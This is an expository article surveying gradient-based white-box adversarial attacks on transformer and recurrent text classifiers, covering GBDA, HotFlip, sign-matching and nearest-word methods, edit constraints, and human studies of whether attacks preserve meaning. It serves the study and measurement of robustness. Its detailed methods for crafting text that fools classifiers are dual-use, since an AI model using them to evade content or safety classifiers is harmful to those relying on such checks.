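# Gradient-based white-box attacks on transformer text classifiers, and why they were rare before 2021

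## What a white-box attack on a text classifier is

A text classifier is a model that assigns a text one of a fixed set of labels, such as positive or negative for a review, or a topic for a news story. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly and deliberately so that the classifier gives a wrong label, although a human reader would still give the right one. A white-box attack finds such inputs by using the weights of the model under attack, called the victim model, and the gradients computed through them. Researchers run these attacks mainly to measure robustness. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe the result of an attack as an upper bound on robustness, since someone may always find a stronger attack. A proof would give a lower bound but is much harder to obtain.

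*Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) gives a typical example. A classifier built on the language model GPT-2 labelled a Reuters story about the growing number of personal computers as science news, with 76% confidence. The attack changed "Market" to "Index" in the headline and "computers" to "consumers" in the first sentence, and the classifier then labelled the story as business news with 98% confidence. A story about "personal consumers" may no longer be the same story, so an attack needs rules about what it may change.

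### From text to label

GPT-2 and BERT, the two most common targets in this literature, are transformers, which are neural networks that process a text as a sequence of tokens. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark, taken from a fixed vocabulary. BERT's vocabulary has 30,000 entries (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, *BERT*, 2018). Common words have their own entries, and rarer ones are split into pieces. In an example from Guo and colleagues, "juicy" becomes "juic" and "y".

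The network computes with vectors, so it first replaces each token with an embedding, a list of 768 numbers in the smaller version of BERT. The embeddings are the rows of a table $E$ with one row for each vocabulary entry, about 23 million numbers altogether. This lookup can also take the form of a matrix product. The one-hot vector of a token has a 1 at that token's place in the vocabulary and a 0 everywhere else, and multiplying it by $E$ picks out the token's row. With an invented vocabulary of three tokens and embeddings of two numbers, the second token gives

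$$(0,\;1,\;0)\begin{pmatrix}0.9 & 0.1\\ -0.8 & 0.2\\ 0.1 & 0.7\end{pmatrix}=(-0.8,\;0.2).$$

In practice, software fetches the row directly. Writing the lookup as a product matters for attacks because it turns the choice of a token into a numerical input, so an attacker can take a gradient with respect to it.

BERT adds two vectors to each token embedding, one for the token's position and one that marks whether it belongs to the first or the second of two sentences. The sums then pass through twelve layers, each of which computes a new vector for every position from the vectors at other positions, an operation called attention. Every position in BERT draws on the whole text, while each token in GPT-2 can attend only to the ones before it, as Hugging Face's documentation page *GPT-2* explains. This difference determines which token is used to predict the label. BERT places a special classification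 token in front of every input and uses that token's final vector. The GPT-2 classifier in vLLM, a software library for running language models, uses the last token because it is the only one that can draw on the entire text.

A final matrix turns this vector into one number per label, called a logit, and the classifier picks the label with the largest logit. Suppose the logits for a news story are 5.0 for world news, 2.0 for business, 0.5 for science and −1.0 for sport. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and scales the results to add up to 1, giving probabilities, here about 94% for world news. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct label. If the story is world news, the loss is about 0.06, and it would be higher if the model gave world news a lower probability.

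Both models acquire most of their weights before training on any labelled data. In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues described the method used for GPT-2's predecessor, which was to pre-train on a large body of unlabelled text and then fine-tune on each task. In pre-training, GPT-2 learned to predict the next word and BERT learned to fill in hidden words. Fine-tuning BERT for classification adds only the final matrix, but it also adjusts every other weight. Devlin and colleagues made three passes over the labelled data for each of their standard language-understanding tasks, and reported that fine-tuning for any result in their paper took at most an hour on one of Google's cloud processors. An attacker who wants exact gradients needs the fine-tuned weights, because the public pre-trained weights are similar but fine-tuning changes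 even the embedding table.

Three kinds of task recur in the experiments. Sentiment classification sorts reviews, such as restaurant reviews from Yelp or film reviews from IMDB, into positive and negative. Topic classification sorts news stories by subject, usually using the AG News dataset. In entailment, the classifier decides whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither; BERT takes both sentences in one sequence with a separator token between them. The BERT classifiers that Guo and colleagues attacked were competent by ordinary standards. They were right on 97.3% of Yelp reviews, 95.1% of AG News stories and 84.6% of pairs from MNLI, the standard entailment dataset, and the GPT-2 classifiers did about as well.

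### The attack as a search

Let $x$ be a text that the victim classifies correctly as $y$. The attacker looks for a text $x'$ that makes the victim's error as large as possible while staying close to $x$:

$$\max_{x'}\; L(x',y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \rho(x,x')\le\epsilon .$$

Here $L$ measures the classifier's error, $\rho$ measures how much the text has changed, and $\epsilon$ is the largest change allowed. A common variant replaces the hard limit with a penalty proportional to $\rho$, subtracted from the objective, so that the attack balances increasing the error against changing the text. This variant suits gradient methods, provided that $\rho$ has a gradient.

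Cross-entropy could serve as $L$, but many attacks use the margin loss, which works on the logits directly. Write $z_y$ for the logit of the correct label and $z_k$ for the others. Guo and colleagues use the form

$$\ell_{\text{margin}}=\max\Big(z_y-\max_{k\neq y}z_k+\kappa,\;0\Big).$$

The attack minimises this quantity instead of maximising $L$. In the news example with $\kappa=3$, the loss starts at 5.0 − 2.0 + 3 = 6. If the attack lowers the world news score to 1.0 and raises the business score to 3.0, the label has already changed, but the loss is still 1. It reaches zero only when business leads by 3. The constant $\kappa$ therefore sets how far a wrong label must lead before this loss stops affecting the search, and a penalty on changes to the text can then guide it.

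Carlini and Wagner developed this kind of loss for targeted attacks on image classifiers, in which the attacker chooses the wrong label in advance. They compared seven objective functions on pictures of handwritten digits. Cross-entropy and the margin between logits both succeeded on all 1,000 instances, but with a randomly chosen target, cross-entropy needed larger changes to the images, an average Euclidean distance of 4.35 against 3.47. The margin is also preferable for untargeted attacks, because its slope with respect to the correct logit is 1 however confident the classifier is. The corresponding slope of cross-entropy is the correct label's probability minus 1, which is only −0.001 at the start of an attack on a classifier that is 99.9% confident.

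### Why gradients suit images better than text

A white-box attack holds the classifier's weights fixed and changes the input, using the gradient of the loss with respect to that input. It computes this gradient by backpropagation, the same procedure that training uses to compute the gradient for changing the weights.

With images this is nearly all there is to it. An image is a list of pixel intensities, and each of them can go up or down a little and leave a perfectly good image. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, needed only one step, the fast gradient sign method, $x'=x+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$, which moves every pixel by the same small amount $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss. An $\epsilon$ of 0.007, the size of the smallest bit in an 8-bit image, was enough to make an image classifier mistake a panda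 for a gibbon. The tiny moves add up: in a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, the output shifts by $\epsilon mn$, which grows with the number of pixels while no single pixel moves further than $\epsilon$. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, took many smaller steps of size $\alpha$ instead, and after each step projected the result back into the set $S$ of allowed images around the original:

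$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{S}\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^{t},y))\big).$$

This is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes as the standard benchmark attack on image models. The set $S$ is easy to define because a norm measures the change, for example the largest change to any pixel (the $L_\infty$ norm) or the Euclidean length of the whole change ($L_2$). For the $L_\infty$ norm, projecting means clipping each pixel to its permitted range.

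Half of this carries over to text. A transformer is differentiable from the embeddings upwards, so backpropagation gives a gradient $g_i$ for the embedding at each position $i$. In BERT, $g_i$ is a vector of 768 numbers that gives the direction in which moving the embedding slightly raises the loss fastest. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the one-hot vector is $E g_i$, which has one number for every entry in the vocabulary. An attacker with the weights can compute all of these gradients in one forward and one backward pass.

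The small step, however, has no counterpart in text. In the three-token example, a gradient step might move the second token's embedding from (−0.8, 0.2) to (−0.7, 0.2). The layers above can process the new vector, and may well produce the wrong label, but no row of the embedding table contains it, so no input text can produce it. *Elephant in the Room* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2020), an evaluation of six attack methods, gives this as the reason why gradient methods for images could not be applied directly to language.

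The difficulty seems to come from the spacing between permitted values, as well as from discreteness. Stored pixels are also discrete, since they are whole numbers from 0 to 255, but Carlini and Wagner ignored this during the search and rounded at the end. Rounding made the adversarial images slightly worse, and when they needed to repair the damage, a greedy search that changed one pixel value at a time never failed. A pixel is never more than half a level from a permitted value, whereas BERT's 30,000 tokens are points in a 768-dimensional space. Rounding a slightly shifted embedding to the nearest token may just return the original token, and a longer step may end at an unrelated word.

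The attacker also cannot skip the gradient and try every change. With BERT's vocabulary, a 50-token review allows about 1.5 million single-token replacements and more than a trillion two-token replacements, each of which would need its own pass through the victim model. Gradient-based text attacks try to use a gradient that is defined everywhere in the embedding space to choose among these discrete replacements. A second obstacle, according to Guo and colleagues, is that no norm captures closeness in meaning. For example, inserting a single "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

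### What the attacker can see

Xu and colleagues define a white-box attack as one that assumes full access to the victim model's architecture and parameters. Anyone has that access to a published model. For example, Guo and colleagues took most of their BERT victims, already fine-tuned, from TextAttack, an open-source library of text attacks. The assumption usually fails for a model behind a web service, where the attacker has less access.

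With score access, the attacker can submit texts and read the probability of each label, which provides a rough substitute for the gradient. TextFooler, a query-based attack in Xu and colleagues' comparison, deletes one word at a time, notes how the scores change, and then replaces words in order of their apparent importance. With label-only access, the service returns only "positive" or "negative", so the attacker can't distinguish a change that brings the classifier close to an error from one that has no effect. Xu and colleagues regard this as the more realistic condition. The term "black-box" covers both conditions, so it is worth checking which one an experiment assumed.

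In a transfer attack, the attacker prepares examples on a different model, to which they have full access, and then tries them on the victim. Xu and colleagues prepared adversarial reviews against older kinds of network and simply gave them to a fine-tuned BERT as test data. Guo and colleagues prepared theirs on GPT-2 but then submitted up to 1,000 candidates per input to the BERT victim, stopping when the label changed, so their transfer attack also uses label-only access to the victim.

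In image experiments by Mądry and colleagues, the most robust classifier of small colour photographs kept 46% accuracy under white-box attack and 64% under the weaker black-box and transfer attacks. Testing with only the weaker attacks would have overestimated its accuracy under attack by 18 percentage points. The risk of such overestimates is the main argument for white-box testing, even where no real attacker would have the weights.

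### Two ways of counting success

Suppose that a test set has 1,000 inputs and that the victim classifies 950 of them correctly. After the attack it classifies 25 correctly. Adversarial accuracy is the share of all inputs still classified correctly, 25 out of 1,000 or 2.5%, and a lower figure means a stronger attack. The attack success rate normally counts only the inputs that the victim got right to begin with. The attack changed the label of 925 of those 950, which is 97.4%. In general

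$$\text{attack success rate}=1-\frac{\text{adversarial accuracy}}{\text{accuracy before the attack}} .$$

The invented figures are close to a real result. Guo and colleagues report that their white-box attack cut BERT's accuracy on AG News from 95.1% to 2.5%, measured on 1,000 random test inputs, which is also a success rate of 97.4%. (The paper's running text gives the starting accuracy as 94.2%, which would make the success rate 97.3%.) With that sample size, chance could move the 2.5% by about one point either way, so small differences between strong attacks mean little.

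Adversarial accuracy on its own can mislead when victim models differ in their original accuracy. An attack that leaves 30% accuracy has changed two thirds of the correct answers if the victim started at 90%, but only half of them if it started at 60%. The success rate avoids this problem, but its denominator needs checking. Counting the 40% of inputs that the second victim got wrong from the start as successes would raise the reported rate from 50% to 70% with no change in the attack.

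Neither measure accounts for how the attack changed the text. Xu and colleagues observe that an attack on a sentiment classifier could succeed by replacing "amazing" with "awful". The classifier's new answer would then be correct, but both measures would count the attack as a success.

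## Deciding what the attack may change

The rules of an attack have to exclude changes that reverse the meaning, such as "amazing" to "awful", and still leave room to find real errors. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) sorts such rules into four kinds. They can require the altered text to keep the original meaning, stay grammatical, share most of its characters with the original, or look unaltered to a reader. Which of these matter depends on the purpose of the attack. For example, a plagiarist trying to get past a checker needs correct grammar, while people who share an illegally copied document may not care that it looks altered.

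In a robustness test, the correct label must stay the same. Keeping the meaning usually ensures this, but not always. Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that separates modern from Early Modern English, where changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. The meaning can also change while the label stays the same, as when a business news story names a different company. Rules that suit topic classification may therefore be too loose for entailment, where a single word often decides the label.

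### Units and edits

Character-level attacks introduce typos, such as "fo01ish" for "foolish". Readers can usually recover the word, so the correct label tends to stay the same. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, had five people label each of the altered texts they checked. On a sentiment task, the annotators' agreement (Fleiss' kappa, where 0 means chance and 1 means unanimity) was 0.50 for TextBugger, which uses typos, and 0.20 for TextFooler, which replaces words. But typos are conspicuous and spelling checkers can reverse them, so Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, left character-level attacks out of their study of human readers. A typo attack may also reveal little about the victim beyond its trouble with misspellings. If the victim's vocabulary consists of whole words, a typo turns a known word into the symbol for unknown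 words. Xu and colleagues tested only word changes for this reason.

Synonym lists contain words, but a transformer reads tokens, so an attack that substitutes a word made of several tokens must choose those tokens together. BERT-Attack, a query-based attack, proposes candidates for each token and scores their combinations. Guo and colleagues point out that the number of combinations can grow exponentially for rare or compound words. Their attack avoids this by replacing single tokens, which are also the units for which the gradient is computed. However, the chosen tokens may change when they are converted to text and tokenized again. The tokens "jui" and "cy" spell "juicy", but the tokenizer splits that word after the "c", so the victim receives a different input from the one the attack optimised. Guo and colleagues report an error rate of about 2% of tokens, and they measured adversarial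 accuracy only after tokenizing the text again.

GBDA (Gradient-based Distributional Attack), by Guo and colleagues, cannot insert or delete tokens. The attack in *Block-Sparse Adversarial Attack to Fool Transformer-Based Text Classifiers* (Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and Frossard, 2022) has the same restriction. This keeps the original and altered texts equally long, so every new token has one original counterpart and the edits are easy to count. But it makes the altered text less natural, since many ordinary rewordings change the length of a sentence. Insertion also allows tests that add to a text while leaving the whole original in place. Wang and colleagues' Adversarial GLUE contains examples with a random web address added, or with a remark such as "and true is true" at the end. They accepted these without human checking, but did not use them on pairs of questions that might be duplicates, where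 an addition could affect whether the questions mean the same thing. An attack that can insert any word can insert "not", so it needs stricter rules about content.

The simplest budget is a maximum number or share of changed words. Wang and colleagues discarded word-level examples in which the attack had changed more than 15% of the words. A percentage limit allows far fewer changes in short texts than in long ones. At 15%, an attack may change one word in an 11-word text and 23 in a 157-word text, roughly the average lengths that Sadrizadeh and colleagues give for MNLI hypotheses and Yelp reviews.

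Neither kind of budget does much to preserve the text's original label. Dyrmishi and colleagues asked 378 people to judge a collection of more than 3,000 short reviews, some original and some altered by nine word-replacing attacks. The attacks changed up to 40% of the words, but the share of changed words did not correlate with whether readers still recognised the original sentiment. Reviews with more changed words did tend to seem more suspicious and less clear, so an edit budget mainly helps keep a text natural.

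### Candidate sets

A candidate set limits in advance which words can replace each word. The set can come from a synonym list or knowledge base compiled by people. For example, SememePSO takes substitutes from HowNet, which describes words by basic units of meaning. Using such a resource keeps the set small and requires no trained model, but the candidates are chosen without regard to the surrounding sentence.

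Embedding neighbours are words whose vectors lie close to that of the original word. Ordinary word vectors reflect the contexts in which words occur, so antonyms, which often share contexts, can be neighbours too. TextFooler therefore uses counter-fitted embeddings. Counter-fitting moves the vectors of synonyms closer together and those of antonyms further apart. A neighbour can still be wrong for the sentence. In an example from Morris and colleagues, TextFooler turned a "surprisingly romantic ride" into a "surprisingly sappy motorbike".

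A masked language model such as BERT uses the context to suggest replacements for a word that the attack hides. These tend to read well, but "terrible" fits almost everywhere that "wonderful" does. In Dyrmishi and colleagues' study, readers gave the right sentiment for 88.8% of the original reviews. The figure was 85.9% for TextFooler and 84.2% for FGA, which use embedding neighbours. It fell to 71.1% for BERT-Attack and 55.4% for both BAE and CLARE, which all rely on masked language models. Guessing between two labels would give 50%. SememePSO reached 63.5%, so taking candidates from a resource compiled by people does not guarantee that the sentiment is preserved either. The attacks also differ in their search methods and other limits, so the candidate set may not explain the whole gap.

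GBDA allows substitutes from the whole vocabulary. This gives the search the greatest freedom and avoids the need for a list of substitutes for word pieces, but it leaves only the measures of meaning and fluency to constrain the changes. In an example from Guo and colleagues, an attack without the fluency measure put the phrase "accessrage negotiations" into a story about Turkey's accession talks with the European Union. With the measure, the result was "accession talks with Barcelona", which is good English but changes the meaning of the story.

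### Measuring meaning and fluency

The Universal Sentence Encoder (USE) turns each whole text into one vector. USE similarity is the cosine of the angle between two such vectors, so identical texts score 1. Morris and colleagues report that on a standard benchmark of sentence pairs, USE scores have a correlation of 0.782 with human similarity ratings, compared with 0.865 for a BERT model fine-tuned for the purpose. These correlations measure agreement over many pairs, so either model can still be badly wrong on individual ones.

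BERTScore compares texts token by token. A transformer computes a vector for each token in context, $v_i$ for the original text and $v'_j$ for the altered one. Each original token is then matched with the most similar token in the altered text:

$$R_{\text{BERT}}(x,x')=\sum_i w_i\,\max_j\; v_i^{\top}v'_j .$$

The weights $w_i$ add up to 1 and are larger for tokens that occur in few documents. Suppose a text has four tokens with weights 0.1, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.5. If the attack replaces the last token with a near-synonym whose match is 0.8, and the other matches stay at 1, the score is 0.90. If it instead replaces the first token with an unrelated word whose match is 0.5, the score is 0.95. The worse replacement scores higher because it displaced a more common token. Words such as "no", "not" and "most" are also common, so BERTScore penalizes only lightly some of the changes most likely to alter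 a label.

Perplexity measures fluency. A language model reads the text from left to right and assigns a probability to each token given those before it:

$$\text{perplexity}(x)=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\Big).$$

A perplexity of 20 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. Perplexity doesn't depend on the original text, so it cannot measure a change of meaning.

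Changing "the food was good" to "the food was not good" reverses the meaning with one edit. Every original token still has a close match in the new sentence, and BERTScore sums over the original tokens only, so "not" adds no term of its own. Perplexity hardly rises, since the new sentence is ordinary English. USE similarity may fall, but the threshold determines whether the change is rejected.

Xu and colleagues compared several automatic measures with crowd workers' judgements, using attacks on a recurrent network with attention, an older design than the transformer. HotFlip, a white-box attack that uses gradients to select word swaps, scored 80.0 at its strongest setting on BLEU, which counts shared word sequences. TextFooler scored 88.5 at a similar strength. USE similarity, on which identical texts score 100, separated the two much more clearly, with 38.1 for HotFlip and 84.1 for TextFooler,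 and the workers also judged HotFlip's paraphrases to be poor. For fluency, sentence probabilities from a language model matched the workers' ratings well. A BERT model trained to recognise acceptable sentences failed because it classified word salad as acceptable. Xu and colleagues used no automatic measure for whether the label had changed, arguing that only people can decide this.

### Limits and penalties

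A hard limit needs no gradient, so it can be a similarity threshold, a grammar checker or a human reader. A penalty in a gradient-based attack does need one. GBDA adds two penalties to the margin loss and minimises

$$\ell_{\text{margin}}+\lambda_{\text{lm}}\,\text{NLL}+\lambda_{\text{sim}}\,(1-R_{\text{BERT}}),$$

averaged over random samples, where NLL is the sum of negative log-probabilities from which perplexity derives. Both measures accept weighted mixtures of tokens, which makes them differentiable. Guo and colleagues set $\lambda_{\text{lm}}$ to 1 and chose $\lambda_{\text{sim}}$ between 20 and 200 on held-out data.

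A penalty doesn't guarantee a minimum similarity, since a large enough drop in the margin loss can outweigh a large change in meaning. Guo and colleagues checked only that the final text fooled the victim model, though they noted that one could filter the samples afterwards.

Sadrizadeh and colleagues use both devices. Their penalty discourages changes at many positions, and they start with a high penalty weight and lower it only when the attack fails. They also count a result as a failure if its USE similarity is below a threshold. The paper does not give the threshold, so readers can't tell how strict the rule was.

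### How human readers judge the results

Morris and colleagues tested whether the usual thresholds agree with human judgement. They took 100 successful examples for each combination of attack and dataset and collected ten ratings of each from crowd workers, who scored their agreement that the changes preserved the meaning from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's changes averaged 3.28 and those of GeneticAttack, another query-based attack, averaged 2.70, both below the minimum of 4 that Morris and colleagues proposed. Asking instead whether two texts are "similar" produces higher ratings, because people call texts similar when they share most of their words.

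They then used further ratings to find stricter thresholds. They raised the minimum cosine similarity between a word and its replacement from TextFooler's 0.5 to 0.9. For the whole text, they set the minimum to 0.98, measured with a BERT-based encoder, so the number is not comparable with USE similarities. They also added a grammar checker. Across five datasets, the attack's success rate against BERT fell from 85–95% to 5–15%. The average rating for meaning rose to about 4 on the three datasets that people judged. Most of the fall in success came from the word threshold. Removing it brought the success rate back up to 53–87%, whereas removing the grammar checker changed it by less than two points.

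The 5% to 15% in the adjusted TextFooler results probably understates the share of texts that have a valid adversarial example, because a threshold strict enough to remove most bad replacements also removes some good ones. In one review, changing "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film" kept nearly the same meaning and moved BERT's prediction from negative to positive, but the attack on this review failed under the stricter rules. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), people replaced the words themselves, trying to preserve sentiment and naturalness, and fooled the classifier with 49% of their texts. That figure depends on how well they followed the instructions, but it suggests that valid replacements are less rare than the adjusted results imply.

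Wang and colleagues report that around 90% of the examples from existing attacks were invalid or ambiguous. This figure includes the 60% to 80% of examples that automatic filters removed before annotation, either because they did not fool the other models or because they changed too many words. Five annotators who had passed a qualifying test then labelled each remaining text. A text survived only if at least four of them agreed and the majority chose the original label. About 30% to 40% of these texts failed for lack of agreement and 20% to 30% because the label had changed, so people rejected roughly half to two thirds of what they saw. That share may be too high for attacks in general, because the filter kept texts that fooled several models, and a text whose meaning has changed is more likely to do that.

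Access to gradients did not make the examples much more valid. On MNLI, the whole procedure removed 96.3% of successful examples from T3 and 95.5% from CompAttack, both white-box attacks, compared with 97.6% from TextFooler. Xu and colleagues found something similar in a smaller sample of 50 texts per attack and setting, where HotFlip and TYC, both white-box attacks, and TextFooler all gave up some of the original sentiment to succeed.

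Dyrmishi and colleagues' study is larger, but its nine attacks do not include HotFlip, which was incompatible with recent BERT-based models. Readers assigned the wrong sentiment to 28.1% of the altered texts and 11.2% of the originals, so the attacks raised the error rate by about 17 percentage points. Suspicion was more common than error, as readers thought a computer had altered 60.3% of the altered texts, against 21.4% of the originals. The sample contained similar numbers of lightly and heavily edited texts where possible, so the rate of suspicion could be lower for an attack that usually changes only a few words. The results also cast doubt on automatic grammar checks. The checker that Morris and colleagues had used found errors in 17.7% of the altered texts, while readers who saw both versions reported new errors in 40.6%.

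### Checking the label on published examples

Readers of a paper on text attacks can repeat the label check on its printed examples. The table shows this check applied to examples from the two white-box papers on transformers.

| Source | Change | Victim's label | Correct label after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadrizadeh and colleagues | "Most" to "Many" rock concerts | neutral to entailment | disputable |
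| Guo and colleagues | "no" to "varying" assigned value | contradiction to entailment | no longer contradiction |
| Guo and colleagues | loops of "worry" to loops of "hell" | entailment to neutral | disputable |
| Guo and colleagues | desert "camel" to desert "animal" | contradiction to entailment | probably still contradiction |
| Sadrizadeh and colleagues | "Linux" to "PC", twice | science to business | still science |
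| Sadrizadeh and colleagues | "0" to "1" star for food | negative to positive | still negative |

In the rock concert example, the first sentence says that the Sultan's Pool, an amphitheatre, stages rock concerts in the summer. It doesn't say what share of all rock concerts take place there, so "Most rock concerts take place in the Sultan's Pool" is neutral. "Many rock concerts take place" there is a weaker claim. A strict reader would still call it neutral, because a handful of concerts would make the first sentence true, but a casual reader could well accept that it follows. Although the victim's 99% confidence in entailment may be too high, the example is poor evidence of an error.

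The pesticide example is worse because the attack removed the negation on which the correct label depended. The first sentence is an instruction not to exceed official limits on pesticide concentrations "where available", which implies that some limits exist. "There is no assigned value" for the maximum concentration therefore contradicts it. The attack replaced "no" with "varying". "There is varying assigned value" is clumsy, but it agrees with the first sentence that values exist, so the victim model's switch away from "contradiction" was correct. Guo and colleagues cite this replacement as evidence that their penalties preserve parts of speech.

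The restaurant review is a more convincing success. A reviewer who gives one star for food and tells readers to go elsewhere for a tasty meal is still negative, yet the victim model classified the review as positive with 97% confidence. The "Linux" example also keeps its label, although it changes the facts of the story. Six printed examples are too few to estimate how often an attack changes the true label, and authors choose which examples to print. Still, the doubtful cases are all from entailment, where the label often depends on quantifiers and negations. Researchers testing attacks on that task could exclude such words from the candidate set, or have people relabel a random sample of the successful examples before reporting a success rate.

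## Stepping in embedding space and returning to the nearest word

Image attacks move an input a short way along the gradient. Early white-box attacks on text applied the same idea to word embeddings and then looked for a real word to put in each changed position. Researchers developed these attacks between 2016 and 2018, mostly against recurrent networks.

### Matching the signs of the gradient

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, attacked an LSTM (long short-term memory network) that classified film reviews as positive or negative. An LSTM is a recurrent network that reads a text one word at a time and passes a state vector from each word to the next. It applies the same weights at every word, so the computation contains a loop, which the chain rule cannot handle directly. They unrolled the loop into a chain with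 one copy of the layer for each word. Backpropagation through this chain gives a gradient for every word's embedding.

The classifier's dictionary held 10,000 frequent words and one extra entry for all others, and each embedding had 128 numbers. The attack repeats four steps until the label changes:

1. Pick a word in the review. The algorithm gives no rule for this choice.
2. Compute the Jacobian, which here means the derivatives of the current label's score with respect to the 128 numbers in that word's embedding, and keep only their signs.
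3. Subtract each dictionary word's embedding from the original word's embedding, and choose the word for which the signs of the difference agree best with the signs from step 2.
4. Put that word into the review and run the classifier again.

With $x_i$ for the embedding of the chosen word, $J_i$ for its Jacobian and $D$ for the embeddings of the dictionary words, step 3 selects

$$w=\arg\min_{z\in D}\big\|\,\mathrm{sign}(x_i-z)-\mathrm{sign}(J_i)\,\big\| .$$

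The difference is the original minus the replacement because the move from $x_i$ to $w$ should go against the gradient to lower the current label's score. Papernot and colleagues differentiated the logits instead of the probabilities because the logits' derivatives are more stable to compute.

Comparing signs ignores the sizes of the derivatives, which can lead to a bad choice. Suppose an embedding has three numbers and the Jacobian is (3.0, 0.1, 0.1). For one candidate, original minus replacement is (−1, 1, 1), which matches the Jacobian's signs in two places. For another it is (1, −1, −1), which matches in only one. The rule picks the first candidate, but taking the dot product of the Jacobian and the actual move (replacement minus original) gives a predicted increase of 2.8 in the current label's score. The second candidate would lower the predicted score by 2.8. HotFlip, published the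 following year, avoids this error by using the gradient's actual values.

Papernot and colleagues ran the attack on 2,000 reviews, and it changed the label of every one. The reviews averaged 71.06 words, of which the attack changed an average of 9.18, or about 13%. The number of changed words is more informative than the 100% success rate, because the loop runs until the label changes, with no limit on the number of edits and no check on meaning. One result was "Excellent wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night", where "Excellent" had replaced "I". A reader would still take this as negative, but it doesn't read like something a person would write. Readers might well disagree about the sentiment of a negative review containing nine strongly positive words. Papernot and colleagues left grammar and meaning to future work.

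All 2,000 were also training reviews. The classifier labelled every one of them correctly before the attack but only 78.21% of separate test reviews, so it had overfitted badly. The average of 9.18 changes was therefore measured on texts that the classifier had largely memorised. New reviews might need fewer changes if the classifier is less confident about them.

### Why a small step may change nothing

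Gong, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Texts with Gradient Methods*, followed the image attacks more closely. They moved the embeddings along the gradient without requiring them to match real words, then replaced each moved embedding with that of the nearest word. To move the embeddings, they used either a fast gradient step or DeepFool, an image attack that looks for the shortest move across the boundary between two labels. On IMDB reviews and Reuters news stories, they reported texts that differed from the originals by only a few words. They withdrew the paper two days after posting it because it lacked "some crucial details", so other researchers' tests are better evidence of how well the method works.

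A two-dimensional example illustrates the main weakness. Suppose the original word is at (0, 0), the only other word is at (1, 0), and the gradient of the loss is (2, −1). A step of 0.2 times the gradient leads to (0.4, −0.2). This point is 0.45 from the original word and 0.63 from the other one, so the nearest-word search returns the original and the text stays the same. A step of 0.4 times the gradient leads to (0.8, −0.4), which is 0.89 from the original and 0.45 from the other word, so the attack replaces the word.

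In general, a step of $s$ times the gradient $g$ ends closer to a new word $w'$ than to the original $w$ when

$$s\,g\cdot(w'-w)>\tfrac12\,\|w'-w\|^2 .$$

In the example this reduces to $2s>0.5$, so the step must exceed 0.25. The left side must be positive, so the gradient predicts a higher loss in the direction of any word reached this way. But the prediction is reliable only near the starting point, and the step may have to be long. If the two words are a distance $d$ apart and the direction between them makes an angle $\theta$ with the gradient, the step must be longer than $d/(2\cos\theta)$.

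Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, so few words lie close to the direction of the gradient. As a rough estimate, suppose that BERT's 30,000 tokens were all equally far from the original token and lay in random directions in its 768-dimensional space. The best-aligned token would have a cosine of about 0.16 with the gradient. To end closer to that token than to the original, the step would need to be about three times as long as the distance between the two tokens, and it would still end about three times that distance from the nearest token. The loss at that point is a poor predictor of the loss at the token. Real embeddings are not random, so the ratio will differ, but the same difficulty arises whenever the angles are wide.

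Long texts add another problem, because an image-style step changes the label by shifting many embeddings slightly at once, while the nearest-word search treats each position separately. If most positions return to their original words, the few that change may not be enough to alter the label.

*TextBugger* (2018), which introduced the typo attack of that name, tested the method on three victims: logistic regression (a linear model), a convolutional network and an LSTM. On two sets of film reviews, a fast gradient step followed by the nearest-word search succeeded on 25.0% to 41.1% of texts, and the DeepFool version on 23.9% to 35.2%. Replacing 10% of the words at random succeeded on less than 3%, so the gradient clearly helped. TextBugger itself reached 80.2% to 95.2%. It uses the gradient only to find important words, then tries several typos and a similar word for each one and keeps the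 change that most reduces the victim's confidence in the correct label. The comparison favours TextBugger, since the nearest-word attacks could not introduce typos, and a different step size might have improved their results. Still, success on less than half of the texts against such simple victims is a poor result for an attack with access to all their weights.

The method did worse on a harder task. *Seq2Sick* (Cheng, Yi and colleagues, 2018) applied it to a model that writes headline-like summaries of news sentences, trying to make chosen keywords appear in the summary. It failed on all 100 sentences. Cheng and colleagues explain that the search ended at points that were not word embeddings and could be far from the nearest one. *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization* (2018) similarly criticises gradient-based text attacks in general as efficient but rarely successful.

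Another way to return to text is to train a decoder, a network that reconstructs texts from their vectors. *On Adversarial Examples for Text Classification by Perturbing Latent Representations* (2024) takes one fast gradient step and passes the result to such a decoder. The attack then no longer depends on which word is nearest, but the decoder must produce sensible text from a vector unlike those it was trained on.

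### Moving only towards real words

Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text*, restricted the directions in which an embedding may move. For each word they take the ten nearest words in embedding space and compute a direction $d_k$ of length 1 towards each one. The perturbation has to be a weighted sum of these directions:

$$r=\sum_{k=1}^{10}\alpha_k d_k ,\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial \alpha_k}=g\cdot d_k .$$

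Applying the chain rule at the original embedding gives the second equation, which measures how fast the loss rises as the embedding starts to move towards word $k$. One gradient step sets the weights in proportion to these slopes.

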